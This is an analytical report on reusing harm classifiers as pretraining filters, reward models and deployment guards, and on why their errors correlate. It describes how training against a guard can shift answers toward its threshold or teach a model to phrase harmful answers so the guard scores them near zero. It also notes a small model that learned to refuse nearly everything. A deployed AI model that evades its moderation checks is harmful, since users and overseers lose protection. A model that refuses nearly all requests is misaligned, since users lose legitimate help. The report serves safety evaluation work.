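Developers can reply that serious training runs don't maximise a harm score alone. The hybrid reward brought Qwen3-4B's refusals down to 5.3%, and Safe RLHF reduces the weight on harm once the model meets the harm limit. OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained with the h·s reward was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts, which can have legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on the rest. Unlike Qwen's guard-only run, *SAVeR²* (2026) adds benign prompts that resemble harmful ones and rewards the model for recognising that it should answer them.

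This is a good reply to the worry about refusals, but a helpfulness term can make harmful answers that the guideline doesn't prohibit more likely. Under a guard-only reward, the ideal optimum leaves the odds of such an answer unchanged relative to other unflagged answers. Under the hybrid reward, the answer earns its full helpfulness score, so training favours it over a cautious answer that is less helpful. If it scores 0.4 higher than the cautious answer and β is 0.2, its odds relative to that answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

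Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. When one judge's guideline omits a harm, a second judge can penalise it only if its own guideline covers that harm. For example, Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for copyright violations, while none of BeaverTails' 14 categories mentions copyright. A developer who used Qwen3Guard alongside a cost model trained on BeaverTails could discourage a model from reproducing whole novels, which the cost model alone would probably allow.

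## The same definition as a filter on a released model

Reinforcement learning makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't rule them out, so developers often put a guard model between the finished language model and its users. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the guard screens each answer and a refusal replaces the unsafe ones. The guard can be the same classifier that supplied the reward, in which case training has already favoured answers that it lets through.

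### Checking prompts, answers and single tokens

Most guards built from language models output their verdict as text. Qwen3Guard receives a list of categories and the conversation, with instructions to judge only the last message. It writes "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial" on one line and any categories of harm on the next. If the last message is the assistant's, it also writes whether the assistant refused. A developer who wants a score can use the logits, the numbers from which a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score as exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)), where z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of "unsafe" and "safe". Logits of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give a score of 0.88.

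The filter checks the prompt before the model answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* distinguishes two approaches to borderline prompts. "Trust-but-verify" lets them through because the model may well answer safely, while "prevent-at-source" stops them even if the answer would have been harmless. If a user asks for a translation of the post about friendships, "trust-but-verify" lets the model translate it and then checks the translation.

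If the guard checks only finished answers, users either wait for the whole answer or read text that nothing has checked. A developer can run the guard repeatedly while the answer grows, but the guard then rereads all the text at each check. With a check every 32 tokens, it reads 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens for a 320-token answer. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard reads each token once. It adds two small classifiers to a Qwen3 language model, one to score the prompt at its end and one to score every token of the answer. It flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, which prevents some false alarms.

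The Qwen team tested this version on 813 answers in which annotators had marked the first harmful sentence. In about 86% of them, the first flagged token fell inside that sentence. Answers that included the model's written-out reasoning were harder. The guard detected harm within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of 569 such cases. On the usual benchmarks, this version's average F1 is about two points lower than that of the version that reads whole answers.

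The streaming guard's definition of harm came largely from that other version. To find where an unsafe answer turns harmful, the team had several language models continue the answer from each token, much as StreamGuard's developers did later. The team marked a token as the start of the harm if Qwen3Guard classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial and a larger Qwen model also classified the text up to that token as unsafe.

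A flag doesn't always mean that something went wrong. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns that even a refusal can trigger one, presumably because the refusal may mention what the user asked for.

An application can delete a flagged passage and try again instead of blocking the whole answer. The Qwen team tested this in a system called CARE, with a 40-token buffer and at most five retries. Safe answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by Qwen3-235B, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. Training with the hybrid reward had brought the same model to 86.5%, so filtering improved safety almost as much as retraining here.

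### What different guards count as harmful

The Qwen team also ran several guards on the same benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores for prompts, multiplied by 100. The last column is for the team's own Chinese test of politically sensitive topics.

| Guard | Aegis | OpenAI's moderation set | Political topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 | 79.5 | 19.8 |
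| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 91.4 | 68.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 76.0 | 81.3 | 72.3 |

WildGuard leads Llama Guard 3 by 17.9 points on Aegis but trails it by 7.4 on OpenAI's set, where it flags too much by OpenAI's standards, so neither model is simply better. The ranking of Qwen3Guard's two modes also reverses between these sets. A 4B version trained without the "controversial" label scored 86.1 on Aegis and 70.2 on OpenAI's set. With the label, strict mode reached 90.9 on Aegis and loose mode reached 80.2 on OpenAI's set, so a single boundary between safe and unsafe had fitted neither set well.

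The choice of mode matters much less for responses than for prompts. For the 8B model, it changes F1 by up to 15.4 points on English prompts but by at most 6.3 on English responses. The Qwen team suspects this is because the benchmarks differ in how they treat borderline prompts.

On OpenAI's set, the guards differ mainly in how readily they flag a prompt as harmful. In *Safety Reconstructed*, WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma 9B and Qwen3Guard 8B score between 85.2 and 88.7 on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all possible thresholds. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, their F1 scores range from 68.5 to 79.1. Because the guards rank these prompts about equally well, a different threshold would remove much of the gap.

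A different threshold probably wouldn't help much with political topics. The Qwen team labeled 862 of that test's 1,412 prompts harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 76. WildGuard scored 17.8 because it missed most of the harmful prompts. Language is not the main reason, since WildGuard scored 82.0 on a Chinese translation of its own test set. Qwen's policy defines the category as spreading demonstrably false claims about governments, history or public figures, but Qwen3Guard's instructions give only the heading. The test is also in-house, which makes it hard for outsiders to check against the written definition.

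*SafePyramid* (2026) notes that most guards classify by a fixed list of harms, apart from those that read a policy at run time. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the first Llama Guard used six categories and later versions use the 13 hazards from MLCommons. A developer who upgrades the guard may therefore also change its definition of harm.

Ding and colleagues tested how well guards work under stricter and looser definitions of harm. Annotators sorted 4,000 prompts and answers into five levels of severity. In the strict setting, everything above "benign" was unsafe, and in the loose setting only the top two levels were. Although the researchers chose a new threshold for each setting, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower in the loose setting than in the strict one. Part of the drop occurs because unsafe texts make up half of the strict test but only a quarter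 of the loose one. If a guard caught 90% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones in both settings, its F1 would drop from 0.90 to 0.82. The rest of the drop suggests that Qwen3Guard's score measures severity poorly.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's moderation classifier in unusual detail. It lists five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Three have subcategories, some of which are allowed. Under hate, for example, annotators should allow neutral statements about a group's identity and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. Neither exception clearly covers a reclaimed slur. The classifier gave eight scores, one for each main category and one each for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and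 graphic violence.

Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, again using AUPRC. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on hate in OpenAI's own test set (0.80 against 0.69), while Perspective scored higher on Jigsaw's "toxic" label (0.98 against 0.93), for which OpenAI has no exact counterpart. In most of the results, the classifier trained on the test's own labelling scheme did better, although OpenAI's classifier slightly outperformed Perspective on Jigsaw's label for identity-based hate.

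The two classifiers were not entirely separate, because OpenAI had trained its own on half of Jigsaw's training data, among other sources. OpenAI later filtered GPT-4o's training data with its Moderation API, so Jigsaw's annotators may have had some influence on that filter too. Their influence may have been slight, because Markov and colleagues found that academic datasets could hurt performance once the team had enough labels of its own, and OpenAI may have dropped those datasets.

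The current moderation classifier is built on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, so the previous classifier helped select the training text for the new one's base model. Strict filtering can make a model worse at recognising harm, but OpenAI reports that the new classifier is more accurate than the previous one.

### Training a model for its filter

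A developer who knows which guard will check a model can train the model to avoid being blocked. Ball and Haupt argue that this training moves answers towards the guard's threshold. If the reward depends only on passing, an answer that barely passes earns as much as one that is plainly safe. Near the threshold, a small error in the guard's score can block a harmless answer or let a harmful one through.

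The drift is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the reward alone. Suppose a guard blocks 50% of a model's answers, while 10% pass narrowly and 40% pass easily. Of the answers users see, 20% are then narrow passes and 80% are easy ones. The ideal optimum for a pass-or-fail reward under a very weak KL penalty is Dymetman's filtered model, which has the same mix, so users would see no change. Real training can depart from this in either direction. Qwen3-4B, trained only to pass its guard, ended up refusing almost everything, and refusals probably score far below the threshold. Ball and Haupt argue for the drift but didn't measure it, because they didn't train a model purely to avoid blocking.

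Their theorem explains why the threshold is a bad place to be. Let t be the guard's harm score and τ the threshold. U₀(t) is the average value to the developer of showing answers with score t, and U₁(t) is the value of blocking them. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. U₁ never falls as t rises, so blocking becomes no less worthwhile as answers look more harmful.
2. U₀ never rises as t rises.
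3. The developer has chosen the best threshold, where U₀(τ) = U₁(τ).

The value of the whole system, U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}, is then lowest at τ. For any score t below τ, the assumptions give U₁(t) ≤ U₁(τ) = U₀(τ) ≤ U₀(t), so showing the answer is the better choice and its value is at least U(τ). Above τ, the same argument works with showing and blocking swapped.

For example, suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and let t be the true probability of harm. Then U₀ = 1 − 2t, U₁ = 2t − 1 and U = |1 − 2t|. U is 0 at a score of 0.5 and 0.8 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so an obviously harmful answer that the guard blocks is worth as much as an obviously safe one that it shows. If blocking is always worth 0, U is 0 above the threshold, and only making the answer safer can raise it.

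Ball and Haupt also give conditions under which the first assumption holds. The most demanding is that the true share of harmful answers never falls as the score rises. An overconfident guard can meet that condition, but a guard that gives near-zero scores to a harm its guideline omits may not. Ball and Haupt accept that their method may then fail, and that training could produce more of the harmful answers the guard misses. The theorem also describes a fixed language model. Training changes the model, so answers with a score of 0.1 may become more harmful or less harmful.

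To move answers away from the threshold, the researchers used the reward

R = u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model and t comes from Llama Guard 2. Without the helpfulness score, an answer with t = 0.45 earns 0.05, while answers with t = 0.05 and t = 0.95 both earn 0.45.

Four small models were trained on 7,880 prompts, some ordinary, some harmful and some written to get round safety training. Llama Guard 2 then filtered their answers, and GPT-4.1 rated the harm in the remaining answers from 0 to 3, with blocked answers counting as 0. The table compares the full reward with each of its two parts.

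| Model | Before training | Helpfulness score only | Guard term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With the full reward, harm fell in all four models, and Qwen2.5-7B stayed about as helpful as before. But Qwen's harm score fell just as far with the helpfulness score alone. Adding the guard term to the helpfulness score clearly improved results only for Gemma. The guard term alone also did well, except that the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything.

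The scores moved away from the threshold. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the adversarial prompts, the share scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%, while average harm fell from 0.28 to 0.06. If the whole improvement came from the 10% of answers that left the middle, those answers must have averaged 2.2 out of 3 for harm, even with the blocked ones counted as 0. That is hard to believe, so training probably also improved answers that Llama Guard 2 had confidently passed.

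This fits the findings of *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a guard is and how often it is right. A guard that is 95% confident and right 75% of the time has a gap of 20 points. Llama Guard 2 averaged 23.2 points on answers, and several of the guards made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 decisions are far from the threshold and 15% of them are wrong, which makes 135 errors. The other 100 are close to the threshold and 45% of them are wrong, which adds only 45, so clearing the close decisions would still leave 135 errors.

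Some confident errors are disagreements about the definition. WildGuard's calibration error was 12.0 points on Aegis but 33.8 on OpenAI's set, where its F1 is also much lower. Other confident errors come from single phrases. When *Safety Reconstructed* revealed prompts a tenth at a time, guards often jumped from a low score to near certainty as soon as an unsafe-looking fragment appeared. A reclaimed slur could well have that effect.

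Confident errors also escape human review if reviewers see only the uncertain cases. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards as routers that block, pass or defer a case, and reports that every public guard tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar type of input.

Ball and Haupt's results have other limits. They capped answers at 96 tokens, roughly 70 English words, so a longer answer could turn harmful after the cutoff. They also trained each model only once. When they used PPO, another training algorithm, the guard term alone made no significant difference to Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 was the main judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated the models trained with the guard term alone as less harmful than before, but it rated the three smaller models as less helpful.

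In another variant, the reward favoured more harmful answers to prompts that looked unsafe, on the theory that the guard would catch them more easily. Llama Guard 2 blocked 360 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers instead of 88, but the average harm users would have seen rose from 0.19 to 0.29. Having a guard filter the model's answers is therefore not enough reason for a developer to treat a clearly harmful answer as harmless.

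### When the reward and the filter are the same classifier

In Ball and Haupt's main experiment, Llama Guard 2 was both the filter and part of the reward. A developer with this set-up will probably see fewer flags after training, but can't tell from the flags alone whether the model has become safer.

The invented classifier from the first section shows why. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are harmful, and it flags 80 of them along with 40 harmless ones. Suppose that after the model's training, the classifier flags only six answers. The model may now write just five harmful answers, of which the classifier catches four and users see one. Or the model may still write 100 harmful answers, worded so that the classifier catches only four and users see 96. In both cases, the other two flags are on harmless answers.

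The developer needs a judge trained on other labels to tell the cases apart. Ball and Haupt used GPT-4.1, and its ratings suggest that harm really fell, at least for the kinds it recognises in short answers.

The choice of filter also affects how much harm is left to remove. Before training, the average harm in Qwen2.5-7B's filtered answers was 0.19 with Llama Guard 2, 0.46 with ShieldGemma 2B and 0.50 with IBM's 125-million-parameter HAP classifier. Ball and Haupt then used each guard as both reward and filter, without the helpfulness score. With the HAP classifier, harm fell to 0.14, so a reward from a classifier for hate, abuse and profanity can reduce harm as scored by GPT-4.1. But helpfulness also fell, from 3.02 to 2.71 on a scale of 1 to 4. Part of the reduction in harm may therefore come from vaguer answers or refusals, which are less harmful under almost any definition.

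There is a good case for using the same classifier as a reward in training and as a filter after release. Ball and Haupt recommend training a model for the filter it will be released with, because the filter then has fewer uncertain answers to classify. They leave open what happens if the developer later installs a different filter. A filter with another definition of harm could catch harms that the reward missed, but it could also block answers that training had made more common.

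Even an unchanged guard may perform differently once training has changed the model it checks. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2's F1 ranged from 70.0 to 88.9 depending on which of ten language models wrote the answers. Developers should therefore measure the guard's errors again after training.

Retraining the guard on live traffic may not expose what it misses. In the process Markov and colleagues describe, OpenAI labelled a random sample of texts, along with texts that scored above a threshold or close to 0.5. If a model has learned to write harmful answers that score near zero, only the random sample can include them. Threatening hate made up 0.03% of OpenAI's random samples, or less than one example per 2,000 texts.

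## Errors the stages share, and why evaluation can miss them

Three checks for harmful text catch more than one check only if they miss different texts. Suppose the pretraining filter, the reward model and the moderation guard each miss 20% of some kind of harm. If their misses are independent, 0.8% of it (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) gets past all three. If all three are the same classifier with the same threshold, 20% gets past, the same as with one check.

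Most real cases fall somewhere between the two. If two checks each miss a share m of the harm, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 for independent checks and 1 for identical ones. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, which is the share that both miss minus m². Each check's misses have a variance of m(1 − m), so the covariance is also ρm(1 − m). With m = 20%, both checks miss 4% of the harm at ρ = 0, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 1. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a version for unequal error rates. They also note that two checks can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone.

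For harmless text, shared errors reduce the total amount flagged. If three checks each flag 5% of it, together they flag 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% at least once when their errors are independent, but only 5% when their errors are identical.

| | Independent checks | Identical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that all three miss | 0.8% | 20% |
| Harmless text that at least one flags | 14.3% | 5% |
| Harmless text that all three flag | 0.01% | 5% |

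Both columns have the same total number of false alarms. Reuse has the advantage of sparing most harmless text, but it flags the same 5% every time. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, use a hiring example to explain why that can be worse. Three companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates. If they reject different people, everyone still has a chance somewhere, but if they all reject the same two, those two get no job. Similarly, if only the guard flags a group's way of writing, the model may still have learned to understand it.

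The same text rarely goes through all three checks, because each stage is applied to different text. The percentages therefore apply to kinds of content, such as veiled threats or friendly posts with reclaimed slurs, not individual texts. If all three checks miss veiled threats, the model can learn from pages that contain them, training with the reward model doesn't discourage it from writing them, and moderation doesn't stop them from reaching users.

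Classifiers with different weights can share such a gap. If a guideline omits one kind of harm that makes up a fifth of all harm, three classifiers that catch everything else will all miss the same 20%. *Whose View of Safety?*, a 2025 study, found a gap of this sort in safety checks for generated images. It compared two classifiers and a group of policy raters with a demographically diverse pool of raters. Both classifiers and the policy raters often missed images that the diverse raters flagged for bias, but they did better on sexually explicit ones.

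A miss rate of 20% may also be optimistic. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), guard models caught an average of 47.9% of unsafe social media content. At that rate, three independent checks would let 14% of unsafe content through, while three identical checks would let through 52%. The guard's miss rate can rise further if the same classifier supplied the reward.

### Separate classifiers also fail together

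Most of the evidence on how strongly errors correlate comes from tasks other than harm detection. Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems, including three from Amazon, Baidu and Google that label text as positive or negative. On one dataset, these three had error rates between 11.0% and 18.1%. If their errors were independent, all three would have been wrong on 0.3% of the texts, but they were all wrong on 6.5%, about 22 times as many. Some of those texts may be ambiguous. The researchers chose not to correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, or for people.

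Improving one system often leaves the errors it shares with other systems in place. Amazon's system corrected 303 of its errors on this dataset between 2020 and 2021, but none were on texts that both other systems had got wrong. Across all tasks, errors on such texts made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct.

Language models, which serve as guards and as judges of other models, show the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on HELM, Stanford's public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer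 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. A different developer is therefore weak evidence that a second judge is independent.

Adding more judges doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

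"Wrong" here means that a judge disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. A third of the items came from those that divided the annotators most, so some of the errors may be reasonable minority readings. The same problem arises with harm labels.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same formula to bias, with a more extreme result. Twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators. Averaging their scores still reduces random noise to 0.29 times that of a single evaluator, so the panel looks much more reliable than it is.

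Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce how often both accepted the same false statement. They tested 15 open-weight models, using probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to judge whether statements were true. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

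The formula for two checks shows why the gain is small. At m = 20%, lowering ρ by 0.1 reduces joint misses by only 1.6 percentage points, while halving m at ρ = 0.36 cuts them from 9.8% to 4.2%. A developer may therefore gain more by making the second check more accurate than by making it more different from the first. But if the developer measures accuracy with labels from a guideline that omits a harm, a check that misses all of that harm can still appear highly accurate.

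### What sharing adds

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Their model has two firms that hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the runner-up in the same ranking, whereas its own ranking would add new information. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the rankings, at some level of accuracy each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if neither used it.

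*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is less pessimistic. It puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Both results are only analogies for a language model's development, because a filter and a guard don't compete for candidates. In both settings, though, an independent judgement can be worth having even when it is less accurate.

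Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested more directly whether shared components lead to shared failures. In one experiment, they trained three models on US census data to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line and health insurance coverage. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same size. The researchers then divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the models failed independently. If three checks each missed the same 20% of cases, that ratio would be 0.2 / 0.008 = 25.

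Across the datasets, training on the same records generally raised the ratio but barely changed the models' error rates. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen little difference between the two arrangements.

The pattern had exceptions. In some settings, separate samples led to just as many joint failures. In tests on photos of faces, models trained from scratch failed together more often than models built on CLIP, a shared image model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning quirks of the face dataset.

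These experiments also leave open the effect of a shared guideline, because they measure only the effect of sharing particular examples. The separate samples came from the same dataset, so their labels rested on the same definitions, and a mistake in those definitions would have affected both arrangements.

### One tool that labels, filters and grades

Shared errors are hardest to notice when the tool that caused them also does the evaluation. Hartmann and colleagues describe a circular use of Perspective in three steps:

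1. Researchers use Perspective's scores as labels for training other classifiers, or for methods that steer what a language model writes.
2. They test the resulting models against Perspective, or on benchmarks that Perspective has labelled.
3. They use Perspective to grade language models built with those labels.

Using Perspective both to filter a corpus and to grade the model trained on it is a shorter version of the same loop. If the filter removes friendly posts with reclaimed slurs, a model that rarely writes such posts gets a better toxicity score. If the filter lets veiled insults through, a model trained on them can write more without getting a worse score. Hartmann and colleagues add that even a test on human-labelled comments may show only "fidelity to that scheme" if the labels come from the same annotation scheme.

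Adding scores from related classifiers doesn't solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores of a group of judges can't reveal an error that all of them share. If three judges each give an answer a harm score of 0.2, the true value could be 0.2, or it could be 0.7 with each judge 0.5 too low. In both cases, the scores are the same and the judges agree exactly.

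Telling the cases apart requires an outside reference or further assumptions. The Qwen team partly provided such a reference by using separate judges to evaluate models trained on Qwen3Guard's scores. But a judge model makes its own errors, and Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the reference look exactly like an error shared by all the other judges. They suggest comparing two references that work in different ways.

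Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that models share some errors without using labels. They pair two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both statements, both models must be wrong about one of them. In their tests, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the method could prove this for at least 11%. It can't detect the error when models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. A classifier that counts every reclaimed slur as abuse is consistent in the same way, so the method would miss its errors too.

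### What human raters found after detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade models, and then had people check the results. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, some of them after removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter left only 22% of the documents.

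The researchers also filtered the models' output. They scored up to four candidate texts with a classifier and returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. They trained a separate classifier for this to avoid filtering and grading the output with the same tool. But its training data came from Civil Comments, whose labels also come from Jigsaw, so the filter and the grader still used related definitions of toxicity. A third method, PPLM, steered the model away from toxic text during generation.

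The team graded the models by having them continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, 25 times each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Measures against toxicity | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |
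| Both filters and PPLM | 8% | 1% |

The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from every model they compared. On average, the raters also found less toxicity after detoxification, and their ratings put the methods in much the same order as Perspective's scores. The human ratings therefore confirmed the circular evaluation's finding that the models had improved.

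Perspective was much less reliable about individual texts. Raters considered far fewer of the continuations it scored above 0.75 toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap grew as the detoxification measures became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false alarms. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

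Even without circular evaluation, the share of flags that are false alarms should rise somewhat as toxic text becomes rarer. If a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, 36% of its flags are wrong when 100 of a model's 1,000 texts are toxic. When detoxification has left only five toxic texts, 93% are wrong, and a developer who keeps lowering the score is mostly removing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues doubt that people would find the models less toxic if the score fell further.

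The human raters' scores also differed from Perspective's on dialect. When the openings were tweets in African American English, the model with the strictest training filter produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic 22% of the time, compared with 14% for white-aligned English. The raters' average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 texts per group. Perspective's known tendency to over-flag the dialect could explain why only its scores showed a gap.

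Welbl and colleagues gave their raters a slightly adapted version of Perspective's annotation instructions. The study is therefore a good test of whether the classifier follows those instructions, but it does little to test whether the instructions cover the right harms. Both the classifier and the raters could label a polite text non-toxic even if it spreads a harmful stereotype, and Welbl and colleagues say their notion of toxicity doesn't cover such harms.

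Unlike Sap and colleagues, the researchers chose not to tell raters about the author's dialect or race, because a language model doesn't belong to any group. For the same reason, they consider it unsafe for a model to generate reclaimed slurs, though they accept that this would be wrong for some applications. One such application may be writing a caption for two friends who use such a slur for themselves.

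The models also became worse at predicting text, some kinds more than others. With the strictest training filter, loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on those that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above. It also rose more for text about actresses than for text about actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both about equally well. The strict filter left far less text to train on, which may explain some of the overall decline.

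Loss can also fail to reveal what an output filter suppresses. Suppose a filter lets each text about actresses through only one time in a hundred. Each of those texts becomes at most 100 times less likely, so its total loss rises by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. For a 100-token text, that is at most 0.046 per token, compared with a normal loss of about 3.4. Welbl and colleagues prove the general bound and warn that small differences in loss don't rule out a large bias.

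### When the grader changes

Jigsaw's unannounced updates to Perspective also affected evaluations. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after its publication. They report a net fall of 49% in prompts scored as toxic, though the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

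The researchers also rescored the toxicity results on HELM, which then covered 37 language models. The leaderboard was only about six months old, but the share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, even though its output had not changed. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so the update mattered most for comparing models in the middle or at the bottom.

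Many researchers unknowingly combined two versions of Perspective in one test. They used published scores from an older version to sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic, then scored the models' continuations with the current version. This made models look less toxic than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, particularly on the toxic prompts, probably because the toxic group still contained many prompts that the newer version scored as non-toxic.

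The same problem can affect a developer who filters a corpus with one version of a toxicity classifier and grades the finished model with a newer one. If the toxicity score falls, the filter may have worked, or the newer version may just be more lenient. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text from one detoxification method with a newer version, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

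### Does reuse make errors grow?

Hartmann and colleagues argue that circular evaluation amplifies errors as well as hiding them, because an error made in filtering is confirmed when the same tool grades the model. In their limitations section, they say that this account rests on "convergent qualitative evidence" and their search of the literature. They did not run an experiment to measure the effect.

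The claim that errors stay hidden has better support. It follows from Afrin and Shihab's proof, and Welbl and colleagues needed human raters to discover how many of Perspective's flags were wrong. But hidden errors don't necessarily grow. With three identical checks, the share of missed harm stays at 20% and the share of wrongly flagged text at 5%, and adding more stages that use the same classifier doesn't change either figure.

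An error grows when one stage makes the next one worse. Reinforcement learning could make answers that exploit the classifier's mistakes more common, and strict filtering could leave a later guard worse at recognising abuse. Evidence supports parts of both mechanisms, but it comes from separate experiments with different models and classifiers. Measuring this growth would require following the same error through all three stages, with and without a shared classifier.

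## How hard the definition is to change later

How hard the definition is to change depends on the stage. Suppose a developer has used one classifier at all three stages and now decides that the post about friendships, and others like it, should count as harmless. The guard can start letting such posts through the same day, but the language model has already learned from a corpus without them, and reinforcement learning has then trained it not to write them.

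### What a change costs at each stage

A moderation threshold is the easiest part to change. Reflection AI's guard model scores each message separately on 14 categories of harm. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) advise users to treat the default threshold of 0.5 as a starting point. An operator who finds the guard too strict about illegal activities can raise the threshold for that category without changing the other 13.

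Changing the threshold doesn't change how texts rank, though. Correcting the ranking takes new labels and more training. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on another guard model, recommends both to operators whose policy differs from the built-in one.

Changing the reward takes more work, because its effects are in the language model's own weights. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) describe the usual routine as collecting new human annotations, retraining the reward model and running reinforcement learning again. The developer can start the new run from a copy of the model saved before the first run. Starting from the released model is riskier, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes, and the old reward may have made the newly permitted ones very rare.

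Editing a pretraining filter does not change an existing model. The developer has to recover the removed text and train on it, either from scratch or in an extra round, and then probably repeat some of the later training. An extra round may partly work, since Wang and colleagues improved OLMo 1B's recognition of toxic comments late in its training. But it is unclear whether adding text late would also restore a model's command of a dialect that the filter had made rare, and a model with one billion parameters is weak evidence about large ones.

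Developers can usually reverse a pretraining filter's definition of harm, because they keep training new models and could drop the old filter each time. They may choose to keep it, as OpenAI did when it reused GPT-4o's weapons filters for its gpt-oss models. Copies of an open-weight model are harder to change because the developer can't recall them.

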